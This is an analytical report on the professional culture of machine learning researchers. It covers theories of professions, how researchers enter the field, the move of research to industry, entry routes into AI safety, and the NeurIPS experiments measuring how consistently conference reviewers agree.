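# The professional culture of machine learning researchers: selection, shared norms, self-regulation and resistance to change

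## What makes an occupation a profession, and where machine learning research fits

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computer science concerned with systems that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It underlies chatbots, machine translation, image recognition and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI). ML researchers work at universities and companies, and over several decades they have developed a professional culture, which includes routes into the field, ways of judging papers, habits about what to publish, and a sense of which worries are respectable.

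The professional culture of machine learning (ML) researchers matters to outsiders because little else constrains their work. Unlike doctors and lawyers, ML researchers do not need a licence to practise. Their employers, general law and, to a large extent, their peers restrain what they do. The same is true in AI safety, the research that aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems, including loss of human control.

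Sociologists have studied professions for about a century and the norms of science for nearly as long. Machine learning research has some features of a profession and some of a science, but it doesn't fit either category well.

### Lists, registers and turf

In this report, a profession is an occupation that claims special knowledge, controls who enters it and sets standards for its own members. The everyday meaning of a professional, anyone who earns a living by a skill, is too loose to be useful. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) illustrates the problem by asking whether opera singers, tarot readers or skilled pickpockets qualify.

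In the 1950s and 1960s, sociologists tried to define professions by listing their traits. Ernest Greenwood's *Attributes of a Profession* (1957) names five. A profession has a body of systematic theory, which members learn before they practise. It has authority over clients, who accept the professional's judgement because they cannot easily check it. It has the community's sanction, usually in the form of legal control over training and admission. It also has a code of ethics and a culture, meaning the values, manners and symbols that newcomers absorb along with the technical material.

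Other writers drew up different lists. Khoury (1980), in *Sociology of the Professions*, compared 26 definitions, including Greenwood's, and found that together they used 14 different attributes. Nine definitions required a test of competence and twelve required service to the public good, but only two required both, and seven required neither. The definitions did not converge over time. Khoury also thought the reasoning was circular, because sociologists had modelled their lists on medicine and law and then found that medicine and law were true professions. If machine learning falls short of such a list, that may therefore show only that it differs from medicine and law.

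Saks (2012), in *Defining a Profession*, prefers to define a profession by its legal position rather than its merit. In his view, which descends from the sociologist Max Weber, a profession is an occupation that has got the state to close its market to outsiders, typically through a legal register of practitioners. Having specialist knowledge helps an occupation win this protection but does not guarantee it or fully explain it. British doctors won their legal standing in 1858, when hospitals were still extremely dangerous and most effective treatments had yet to be developed. American pharmacists and optometrists had similar training but different legal powers to diagnose and prescribe. Saks admits that writers of his own school often assume the worst about professional self-interest without checking. An advantage of his definition is that one can look up whether a register exists.

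Andrew Abbott's rival account, in *The System of Professions* (1988), gives licences and codes much less weight. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study*, he remarks that beauticians have licences and estate agents have codes of ethics. He focused instead on jurisdiction, meaning an occupation's control over a kind of problem. Occupations constantly fight over jurisdictions. Psychiatrists fought social workers for the right to treat the mentally ill, and medicine took over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. Abbott argues that the winners are the occupations whose knowledge is abstract enough to redescribe a new problem as one they already know how to handle. The theory has many variables and no formula for weighting them, so it can indicate where a fight will break out but not who will win, as a 2019 review also titled *The system of professions* observes.

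### The norms of science

Most scientists also lack licences. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton attributed their reasonably good behaviour to four norms, which he inferred from scientists' habits, their writings, and their indignation when someone broke a norm.

- Universalism: scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it, and should open careers to anyone with the ability.
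- Communal ownership (Merton's word was "communism"): findings belong to everybody. The discoverer keeps only the recognition, and secrecy is a breach.
- Disinterestedness: the institution should reward honest work whatever the scientist's private motives.
- Organised scepticism: scientists should suspend judgement until the evidence is in, and no belief is exempt from scrutiny.

Merton thought scientists follow the norm of disinterestedness, and so cheat less than other people, because rivals and fellow experts can check their results, which makes cheating unlikely to succeed. He found no good evidence that scientists are more honest than others. He contrasted science with medicine and law, where practitioners serve lay people. A doctor can exploit a patient's inability to judge the treatment, while a physicist writing for other physicists has no such opportunity. But Merton added that when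 scientists deal mainly with lay people, control by peers weakens and the temptation to evade the norms grows.

Thirty years later, Ian Mitroff followed 42 prominent scientists who studied the lunar rocks, over three and a half years of the Apollo missions. In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he concluded that each of Merton's norms has an opposite that scientists also follow in practice. They weigh a claim partly by who made it, keep results to themselves until they are ready, pursue their own interests, and cling to a favourite theory despite contrary evidence.

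Mitroff thought science needed both sets of norms. A scientist who dropped an idea at the first bad result would never learn whether the result was wrong. But Mitroff also wrote of the norms that "if any were unrestrained, science would probably collapse", in a passage that Phil Davis quoted on a library mailing list. So secrecy or stubbornness among ML researchers does not by itself show that the field has stopped being scientific. To judge that, one also has to know what keeps them in check.

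### How ML research is organised

Researchers in most sciences publish in journals, but ML researchers publish mainly at conferences. These receive thousands of papers a year, send them for peer review (evaluation by other researchers) and publish the ones they accept. Three conferences cover the whole field: ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), NeurIPS (short for Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Others serve a subfield, such as CVPR for computer vision, ACL for language and ICRA for robotics. There are a few journals, but papers in them matter little, except for the occasional one that a company publishes in *Nature* to showcase its work.

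Citations give a rough idea of the relative sizes of subfields. As of 2022, the vision conference CVPR drew about five times as many citations as the language conference ACL, which drew a little under twice as many as the robotics conference ICRA. Language was already gaining on vision by then, and the rise of chatbots since has probably changed these proportions considerably.

Researchers usually post a paper as a preprint on arXiv, a public server, often months before a conference publishes it. Colleagues hear of it by word of mouth or on social media. By the time reviewers decide whether to accept the paper, much of the field may already have read, used or dismissed it.

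Machine learning researchers work mainly in universities and industry. In universities, a professor usually works with a group of doctoral students. In industry, the most prominent employers are the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. These companies can afford more data and computing power than university groups, so they make most of the progress that comes from scale. University groups can still contribute where a clever idea improves results.

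Machine learning researchers are hard to count because the field, unlike a licensed profession, has no register of members. Anyone who wants a figure has to count something else, such as conference authors or job titles, and decide whether to include the student who published once and left or the engineer at a frontier lab who has never published.

### ML against Greenwood's list

Greenwood's first trait was systematic theory, meaning a body of abstract propositions from which practice follows. ML researchers have specialist knowledge, but deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and underlies nearly all current systems, has few such propositions. It is closer to engineering than to applied mathematics. Researchers try things, measure the results and keep what works, and they often cannot explain why a given trick helped.

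The same field does extremely well on Abbott's test. Vision, speech and language once had their own specialists and techniques. Deep learning researchers redescribed all three as a single problem, training a network on examples and measuring its errors, and within a few years most of the older techniques were obsolete. Probably few of the professions Abbott studied took so much territory so fast. People outside computer science lost territory too. According to the 2019 review of Abbott's book, Google has seized information retrieval from librarians.

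ML researchers largely lack authority over clients. A few consult, but most answer to an employer, a funder or a reviewer and never meet the people their systems affect. So ML has no equivalent of a doctor's duty to put the patient's interests first. Merton's condition also applies here. When ML researchers wrote only for each other, they were in the same position as physicists. Frontier labs now sell their models to a public that cannot check the companies' claims about them, so the researchers are closer to the position of doctors but don't have doctors' obligations.

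ML research also lacks community sanction, at least in the form of law. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that anyone may practise software engineering without a licence. In several countries, the law does not recognise software occupations as regulated professions. Doctoral programmes, hiring committees and conference reviewers do turn away most of those who apply, but they control access to money, prestige and computing power, not the right to do the work. A person whom all of them have rejected may still train a model at home and release it.

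ML has many ethical codes. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, list a range of them, from the "don't be evil" line in Google's code of conduct to standards from the engineers' association IEEE, and complain that most are hard to enforce. A medical code has force because doctors who break it can lose their licences. ML researchers don't need a licence, so a code for them depends on their agreement, or on an employer or conference imposing it.

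The fifth trait, culture, is the one ML most clearly has. Researchers share a calendar of conference deadlines, a vocabulary, heroes, and a faith in benchmarks, the fixed tasks and datasets on which they compare systems by score. But part of that culture belongs to particular companies rather than to the field. Saks mentions a distinction between occupational professionalism, in which colleagues across an occupation set the standard, and organisational professionalism, in which a powerful employer sets it. Research at a frontier lab looks increasingly like the organisational kind.

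### No one to strike off

Peer scrutiny tests whether a result is true. On Merton's account, this is why physicists, who have no licence either, do not need one. But it does not protect against a dangerous AI system, which may do exactly what its makers report. An accurate report of a model that can break into computer networks would pass every check Merton had in mind.

No body within machine learning research has the power to bar anyone from practice. If a researcher builds and releases something that most colleagues regard as reckless, a conference can reject the paper, an employer can dismiss the researcher, and former friends can decline to collaborate. But another company can hire the same person the next week, and the work can continue. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* asks what use a set of standards is if there is nobody "on whom" to impose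 them.

The gap also weakens researchers who want to behave well, because an engineer who refuses to build something can expect the employer to find someone who will. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposes making AI development a single profession modelled on medicine, so that the same code would oblige any replacement to refuse too. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines suggest a narrower measure, a regulated post of "AI Architect". A company would need the Architect's signature to call its product trustworthy, much as a construction project may need a chartered engineer's, and an Architect who signed improperly would risk discipline and court action. This requirement would give the Architect a reason to refuse that management could not easily dismiss.

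These are arguments from analogy, since nobody has tried either scheme, and the analogy is weak in places. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* concedes that it is hard to say who counts as an AI professional. Hundreds of people may contribute to one frontier model, and executives, who would need no licence, usually decide whether to release it. Saks also points out that closing a market tends to raise the income and status of those inside it. A licensing board made up of senior staff from the largest labs might be better at keeping competitors out than at keeping the public safe. The narrower proposal seems more workable because it needs only one accountable person per product, not an agreed boundary around the whole field.

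Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt expect less from the professional route. In the Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance* (2019), they accept that professional norms can play only a limited part in governing AI, but they think other forms of accountability can draw on them. For instance, a court deciding whether a developer was careless needs some picture of what careful developers do. It could base that picture on the field's own habits, even though the field cannot punish anyone for departing from them.

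## How people get into the field

People enter machine learning research through a series of small decisions that others make for their own purposes. A doctoral student agrees to help an undergraduate, a professor picks a few applicants out of a hundred, and a company offers a summer internship. The field has no licensing exam, so nobody formally decides that a person has become a researcher. The usual route takes about ten years from the first lecture to the first research job.

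The best figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the latest edition of an annual survey of university departments. They cover North American doctoral programmes in all of computing, not just machine learning. On average, 73% of the US institutions reply, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), so the totals are somewhat too low. AI and machine learning are the largest specialty among new computing doctorates, accounting for 28% of them in an earlier edition that Inside Higher Ed reported.

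### A first research project

Good grades alone rarely get anyone into a strong doctoral programme, so an undergraduate who wants a research career needs a research project. *Advice to Prospective Students*, written by a machine learning professor at the University of California, San Diego for people hoping to join the lab, describes how to get one. Students first take the professor's course, unless they already know the material. Then they propose a topic and find a doctoral student in the lab who will help with the daily details. The professor doesn't promise weekly meetings. In practice, the decision to take on a newcomer often falls to a doctoral student with deadlines, who has to guess whether the newcomer's work will justify the time spent helping them.

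Few records exist of students who drop out at this stage. They probably include many who attend a college without a machine learning lab, need paid work, or discover the subject in their final year.

US universities have also lost some of the money for these projects. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, describe a researcher who lost the chance to train nearly a dozen undergraduate assistants when the National Science Foundation turned down two proposals. Both work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research funding, so they have a reason to pick severe cases. The pool of undergraduates is shrinking too. Fortune (2026) reports that undergraduate computing enrolment at four-year institutions fell 8.4% in the year to spring 2026.

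### Doctoral admission and the supervisor

In many American labs, the professor who would supervise an applicant, and often pay them, also decides whether to admit them. Applicants name the labs they want to join. About 120 people name one San Diego lab in a typical year, which its professor considers normal for machine learning groups there. Five or six get offers and one or two join. The main limit is funding rather than a shortage of capable applicants.

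For applicants who already have a master's degree, the professor mainly looks at publications. One or two papers at the conferences where the lab itself publishes are "almost a necessity". Applicants straight from a bachelor's degree need relevant project experience, though not necessarily a paper. Dettmers's (2018) guide to doctoral applications in deep learning already assumed that readers probably had at least one publication. Jahin, an applicant who came from industrial engineering, now advises people aiming at the top 20 programmes to publish first-author papers at leading conferences. Professors who select applicants by their publications are, in effect, relying partly on the judgment of anonymous conference reviewers.

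Most supervisors consider an applicant's pedigree as well as their papers. *Forecasting Success of Computer Science Professors and Students* (2023) notes that committees implicitly weigh how selective an applicant's previous university was. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of doctoral applications to one university, includes the fame of an applicant's referees among the variables that predict admission. It measures fame by the highest h-index among the referees (a researcher with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each). An undergraduate is unlikely to get a letter from a famous researcher unless their university employs one.

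Astronomers have the same trouble with letters. *On the Use of Letters of Recommendation in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2024) argues that letters pass on existing inequities, that committees struggle to trust them, and that committees really want direct evidence of research. In most applications, only a published paper provides that evidence. So the emphasis on papers may be fairer than what it replaced, even if it shifts the competition to an age when few people have had a chance to publish.

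The Computing Research Association gives the following totals for 2025. The last column is simple division.

| Group | Applications | Offers | Offers per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47,267 | 5,955 | 13 |
| Domestic | 10,817 | 1,710 | 16 |
| International | 36,450 | 4,245 | 12 |
| Men | 30,664 | 3,797 | 12 |
| Women | 9,612 | 1,367 | 14 |

The rates are rough, and slightly too high because more departments reported offers than applications. They are also per application rather than per person. A strong candidate may apply to ten places and receive four offers, and only 3,140 new students enrolled.

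Competition for places increased sharply before 2025. In the 63 departments that the association has tracked since 2020, international applications rose 88% between 2022 and 2025, and domestic applications rose 44%. The number of new computer science doctoral students in those departments peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and was 1,446 in 2025, 15% lower than in 2024.

The squeeze has since spread, although the newest figures cover all subjects. Harvard cut its doctoral places in the sciences by 75%, according to the student newspaper, cited in Axios' *The shrinking future of Ph.D.s* (2025). Miller and Smith report that admissions for autumn 2026 fell 15% at 55 leading research universities. International applications fell 21%, while domestic ones rose 3%. Miller and Smith attribute the drop in admissions to uncertain federal grants, since admitting a student commits a department to five or six years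 of costs.

People drop out after admission too. The Computing Research Association counted 2,400 students who passed their qualifying exam in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many left. Miller and Smith mention students who lost a grant midway and had to abandon a thesis and find a new supervisor. For most students, the supervisor is also the main source of co-authors, introductions and ideas about which problems deserve attention, so those forced to change supervisors lose some of this support as well as time.

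### Internships and the first job

Doctoral students in machine learning commonly spend a summer or two as interns at a company. Research teams choose interns largely for papers and skills close to the team's own work, so students whose topics interest no company are less likely to get a place. Having a supervisor with friends in industry helps. Interns get computing power that their universities can't provide, and the company gets to assess them for a job. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Machine Learning PhDs* advises students to get industry experience during the degree.

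Among people who finished a computing doctorate in the United States in 2025 and whose job type the association knew, 61.7% took a first job in industry and 32.2% in academia. Eleven people out of 1,515 were unemployed. Departments did not know what had happened to another 578, some of whom may have struggled to find work.

In the tracked departments, the industry share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a third-party summary of Stanford's yearly report on AI, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, with the new PhDs going into academia, "a notable reversal". The dip in the association's data fits that account, but the rebound in 2025 suggests that the dip was temporary.

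The job market looks much worse for people without a doctorate. The Texas Tribune (2026) cites unemployment of 7% among recent computer science graduates and 7.8% among computer engineers. AI coding tools may be one cause, and MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* relays Stanford's view that AI's disruption of work is "hitting young workers first", but job postings for software developers have been falling since a hiring boom in 2022. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* lists five possible reasons students are turning away from the subject, and warns that the data cannot separate them.

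None of this measures the hiring of junior machine learning researchers. Few new PhDs are known to be out of work, so there is little sign that AI tools had displaced them by 2025. The tools could still reduce research opportunities for undergraduates. Coding agents can now do much of an undergraduate assistant's work, such as cleaning data, running baselines and plotting results, so busy doctoral students may stop taking on undergraduates. This is a guess, but it would be worth checking, because a shortage of first projects would not show up in the hiring of new PhDs for five years or more.

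### How research moved into companies

In 2004, about 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry. By 2020, almost 70% did. Companies also hired eight times as many AI professors away from universities as they had in 2006. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented this shift in a 2023 paper in *Science*, which MIT Sloan summarises. Thompson concluded that academics were getting priced out.

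He meant computing power as much as salaries. In 2021 the average industry model for image recognition had 29 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the average academic one. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Companies, alone or with universities, held the best score on a set of 20 benchmarks 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

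Academia's share has not recovered since. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, academia produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. The research group Epoch AI hand-picks the list of notable models, and its criteria, such as record scores and many citations, favour whoever can afford large training runs. Although a university group with an elegant result on a small model would often not appear, one academic model is still very few.

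Pay is harder to measure, because companies don't publish individual offers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This claim comes from a competitor and concerns a small group of established people, not new graduates. But universities can't match even far smaller offers, and doctoral students can see what professors in their department accepted or turned down.

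The main effect on the professional culture is a change in who judges newcomers. In 2000 their prospects depended mostly on professors. Now a few companies offer the most sought-after jobs and own nearly all the equipment for training frontier models, and their managers decide which skills count.

### Who gets through

Women made up 24% of applicants of known gender to computing doctorates in 2025, 26% of those with offers, 24% of new computer science doctoral students and 23.6% of those who earned the degree. The share barely changes from one stage to the next, so most of the gap arises before anyone applies. Women who apply get offers slightly more often than men.

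The gender gap in computing goes back decades. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) cites earlier work showing that women earned 37% of US computer science bachelor's degrees in 1984 and only 20% in 2006. The usual explanations it lists include less exposure to computers in childhood, unfriendly classrooms and a stereotype that the field has nothing to do with helping people. Stanford HAI finds that no country is near gender parity among AI researchers and developers, and that none has made meaningful progress since 2010. Saudi Arabia has one of the highest shares of women, at 32.3%.

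The field is far more mixed by nationality. In North America, 64% of new computer science doctoral students come from abroad. Among US residents of known race or ethnicity who earned a computer science doctorate in 2025, 57.9% were White, 30.9% Asian, 4.8% Hispanic and 2.6% Black. However, the United States is attracting less foreign talent. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving there each year has fallen 89% since 2017, and it fell 80% in the last year alone. China now leads in the number of AI publications and produced 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024.

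The production of notable models is more concentrated by institution than by country. Since 2014, Google has produced 191, more than twice as many as second-place Meta. The leading universities, Stanford and Tsinghua, have produced 26 each.

Tao and Varshney asked whether background also affects what people work on. From all 71,605 machine learning papers on arXiv up to September 2020, they selected the 1,077 that their authors had also tagged "computers and society". This tag covers much of the work on fairness and AI for social good. They sorted the 103,094 authors into those who had written only papers with the tag, only papers without it, or both, and used software to guess each author's gender and ethnicity from their name.

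The average estimated probability of being male was 0.79 for authors with no society papers, 0.78 for those with both kinds and 0.73 for those with only society papers. In the society-only group, estimates were higher for Hispanic authors (0.097 against 0.077) and Black authors (0.071 against 0.057), and much lower for Asian authors. All these trends were statistically significant. The share of White authors also rose, contrary to the hypothesis that underrepresented groups are the ones drawn to this work, though it rose more among women than men.

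Tao and Varshney's explanation builds on the distinction between insiders and outsiders drawn by Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied the norms of science. A Black woman who studies biased face recognition is an insider to the experience of discrimination but an outsider to machine learning. Tao and Varshney expect established researchers to discount knowledge from lived experience, and then either push research like hers out of the field or widen the field to include it. Their example is a June 2020 dispute over image-sharpening software that altered people's apparent race.

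The data support a weaker claim than this. Guessing ethnicity from names is unreliable, and the software was trained on the US census and Florida's voter roll, while the authors came from all over the world. A bigger problem is that people who wrote both kinds of paper had almost the same demographic estimates as those who wrote none about society, with slightly lower estimates for Hispanic and Black authors. Nearly all the difference comes from the 1,904 authors who wrote only about society. Many of them may be lawyers, sociologists or policy researchers who never tried to enter machine learning. If so, the study partly compares disciplines rather than the choices of machine learning researchers.

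### The separate route into AI safety

People can also enter AI safety without doing a doctorate. Programmes such as MATS, in Berkeley, California, match newcomers with an established safety researcher for a few months and pay them a stipend. Some frontier labs run similar fellowships. Mentors usually choose their own fellows, often using a trial task, and a strong programmer with no papers can get in. Many fellows then move to labs or safety organisations. Charitable funders also give grants to people who want to retrain or to work on a problem independently.

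A trial task tests ability more directly than a letter from a famous professor does. A project of a few months also favours people who work fast and topics that yield results fast, such as experiments on existing models. It favours people who can move cities for a short contract with no promise of another, and people who already believe that AI might do severe harm, since few others would apply.

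That last filter begins long before anyone applies. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, ends its profile of the machine learning PhD by offering to help readers who want to use the degree to improve the world. Some people therefore enter an ordinary doctoral programme already intending to work on safety, and the two routes overlap. But a doctoral committee mostly cares whether such an applicant can do research, while a safety funder has good reason to ask about motives as well, because a grant to someone who privately thinks the problem is silly would probably be wasted.

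### Entry without permission

Machine learning research requires no licence, so the field is much more open to newcomers than medicine. Someone without a degree can watch free university lectures online, download the code for a published model, change something, measure the effect and post a paper about it, though readers may ignore the paper.

Universities also offer several routes into the field. Georgia Tech's *Admissions* page lists nine home schools through which students can enter its machine learning doctorate, including mathematics and aerospace engineering. In *Doing ML Research*, Rieck, a mathematician by background, rejects the complaint that the field is unwelcoming and thinks it badly needs more theorists.

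But Rieck also explains habits that people inside a lab pick up in casual conversation and a newcomer wouldn't guess. Reviewers expect ablations, experiments that switch off one component of a system at a time to find which one produces the gain. They like tables that compare a method with many others on many datasets. Authors should repeat their runs and report how much the results vary, though some established researchers don't. A mathematician who submits a correct proof and one neat example may be rejected without learning why.

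The field is also less open when the work requires a large budget. Anyone can write a machine learning paper, but hardly anyone has the money to train a frontier model, and a talented outsider can't make up for that by working harder. Although the field as a whole is easier to enter than any licensed profession, the few hundred jobs with the most influence over frontier systems may well be harder to get into than medicine.

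### Do gatekeepers select for opinions?

Critics sometimes argue that researchers agree with one another, for example about whether AI is dangerous, because the field lets in only people who think alike. Surveys can measure how much they agree, if at all. Any agreement could come from selection, if gatekeepers prefer people with a certain view, from self-selection, if people with that view are the ones who apply, or from training, if people change their minds after they arrive. It could also come from people leaving because they disagree.

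Separating these causes would require a study that asked people the same question before they applied and again years later, whether or not they got in. A survey of current researchers cannot do this. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of maths and computing graduates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, compared with 40% of those who apply for doctorates and 38% of those admitted. Five years later, 25% of the admitted group, including those who left, think so. Self-selection then accounts for 10 points of the 25-point gap, admissions committees for 2, and changes after admission for 13. If belief among narrowly rejected applicants fell by 8 points over the same five years, the news probably changed everybody's views, and training would account for about 5 of the 13 points.

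Part of the data for such a study exists. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* uses a university's records of its applicants, with their grades, research experience and referees, and links those who enrolled to their later papers. Someone other than the university would have to collect the applicants' opinions, because applicants would tell the university what they thought the admissions committee wanted to hear.

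Until somebody does such a study, the case for direct selection looks weak. Supervisors and existing studies list papers, projects, grades, letters and the prestige of the previous university as criteria, but not opinions about risk. Indirect selection is more plausible. An applicant with two conference papers has already spent a year or more learning what reviewers like, in a lab whose members share a view of which problems are serious. Some of the training therefore happens before selection, and even the proposed study would count it as self-selection unless it began with first-year undergraduates.

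Evidence on motives is limited. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 254 people with recent AI doctorates from top US universities. Asked why they had chosen an American programme, 82% named the quality of the education as a top reason and 48% named future job opportunities. These ordinary ambitions don't show what respondents thought about risk, but they suggest that most entrants had not come to slow the field down.

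Self-selection is much more plausible for the safety fellowships, where concern about AI is almost required to apply. A poll in which most fellows expected a catastrophe would mainly measure who had applied. The same is true of a poll in which most frontier lab staff expected things to go well, since people who think the labs are reckless tend not to work there. Either group could still be right. People who study a subject for years may come to agree because they have seen the same evidence, and the proposed study would count that as an effect of training too.

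## How conferences decide which papers count

Conference reviewers indirectly influence researchers' careers, because institutions use publications to help decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. ICLR's organisers acknowledge this in a post about the conference's rules for 2027. They say that reviewers judge a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to check, and its importance, which is "entirely subjective". The organisers think a shared taste in problems defines a research community.

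NeurIPS has twice measured how much reviewers agree. Both times, the results suggested that a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### From deadline to decision

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR use much the same review process on different calendars. For its 2027 conference, ICLR set a paper deadline of 25 September 2026. Authors see their reviews on 5 November, have until 18 November to respond to the reviewers, and get a decision by 16 December.

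Authors submit a PDF without their names on it. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook allows nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices. If a paper breaks the formatting or anonymity rules, organisers reject it without sending it to reviewers, which researchers call a desk rejection. Reviewers aren't told who wrote a paper, but many will have seen the preprint, with names, on arXiv.

Most of the matching of reviewers to papers takes place on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review. Its software looks for reviewers whose expertise fits the paper and excludes the authors' relatives, supervisors, current and recent colleagues, and recent co-authors. Reviewers can also bid by marking the papers they would like to review.

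A paper normally gets at least three reviews, each with a score. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reprints the ten-point scale that NeurIPS used in 2014. A 6 meant that the reviewer leaned towards acceptance but thought "leaving it out of the program would be no great loss". A 10 meant that the reviewer would consider never reviewing for NeurIPS again if the conference rejected the paper.

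The authors then reply, and reviewers may change their scores, though not always because the reply persuaded them. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs complain that some reviewers raised their scores just to end the argument, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private.

An area chair, who handles a batch of papers, leads the private discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare standards across batches, and the program chairs make the final decision. The average score isn't binding. In 2025 many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked and often succeeded, while some papers with high scores were rejected because an area chair found a serious flaw late in the process. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a 2026 pilot in which area chairs write a first summary before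 the authors reply, so that authors know which objections matter.

The chairs of NeurIPS 2025 deny working to a quota. They accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold and say space played a negligible role. But ICML's acceptance rate stayed between 26% and 28% from 2023 to 2026 while its submissions nearly quadrupled. A fixed standard of quality would be unlikely to produce such a steady rate in a field changing so fast. Conference chairs probably have a normal rate in mind, even if nobody enforces it.

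### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two groups of reviewers judge them independently. Beforehand, Cortes guessed that the groups would disagree on 25% of these papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median forecast on a public prediction site was around 30%.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger repeat as program chairs in 2021, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). This time the committees did not know which papers had a duplicate. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the counts.

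| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (2021: includes 118 that authors withdrew) | 101 | 580 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| One committee's accepted papers that the other did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| The same share if both had chosen at random | 74% | 77% |

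The forecasters were roughly right about 2014, since the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. But two committees that each reject most papers will agree on many of them by chance, so acceptances are more informative. In 2021 each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. If they had chosen at random, the second committee would have rejected 77% of the papers the first accepted. It actually rejected 51%, which is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The 2014 result is also about a third of the way.

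The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40 of the papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of accepted papers could be expected to be accepted again in a second review. Using the conference's overall acceptance rate of roughly 23%, rather than the 26% among these papers, also changes the share rejected by the other committee to about 56%.

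Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no obvious change in consistency. Their 23% disagreement rate counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, although no committee decided on them. Without those papers, the rate is 27%, almost the same as in 2014. Either way, the growth up to 2021 does not seem to have made decisions more arbitrary. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise from ICLR's reviews instead of having two committees judge the same papers. Its simulation for 2021, with three reviewers per paper, matches the NeurIPS result.

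Some of the disagreement is harmless. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go either way, and counting these near misses as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16%. But in 24 cases, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite conclusions.

The committees agreed least about the most prestigious decisions. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlights", which look impressive on a CV. The two committees in 2021 chose 29 and 25 papers for these honours and agreed on only three. If the conference had accepted every paper that an area chair considered a possible acceptance, about a third of submissions, each committee would have rejected 43% of the papers the other accepted, rather than 51%. Accepting fewer papers to raise standards would therefore probably make a conference's decisions more arbitrary.

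### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: a quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, the general harshness or generosity of the reviewer, and that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. They wrote this as

score = shared quality + reviewer's offset + individual opinion

and estimated how much each part varied. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Chairs can correct for a harsh reviewer because the same person scores several papers. What remains is half shared and half individual opinion. In a simulation with these proportions and three reviewers per paper, about 62% of accepted papers survived a second review. That is more than the 50% in the experiment but within its margin of error. Adding reviewers makes decisions more consistent, but each extra reviewer helps less than the one before.

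The part of a score that reviewers agree on could reflect a shared fashion or prejudice rather than quality. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly even though they were judging papers on the wrong basis.

To judge the decisions, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers online, and among these the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

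That overstates a little how well reviewers identify poor papers, since 0.22 is a weak correlation. It may also slightly understate how well they identify good ones, because accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations also depend on how fashionable the topic is and how famous the authors are. Even so, a score that can't separate influential accepted papers from forgotten ones is a poor basis for ranking young researchers. Cortes and Lawrence advise against judging individuals by their number of top conference papers, and note that companies had begun to use such counts in performance reviews.

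### Twenty thousand submissions

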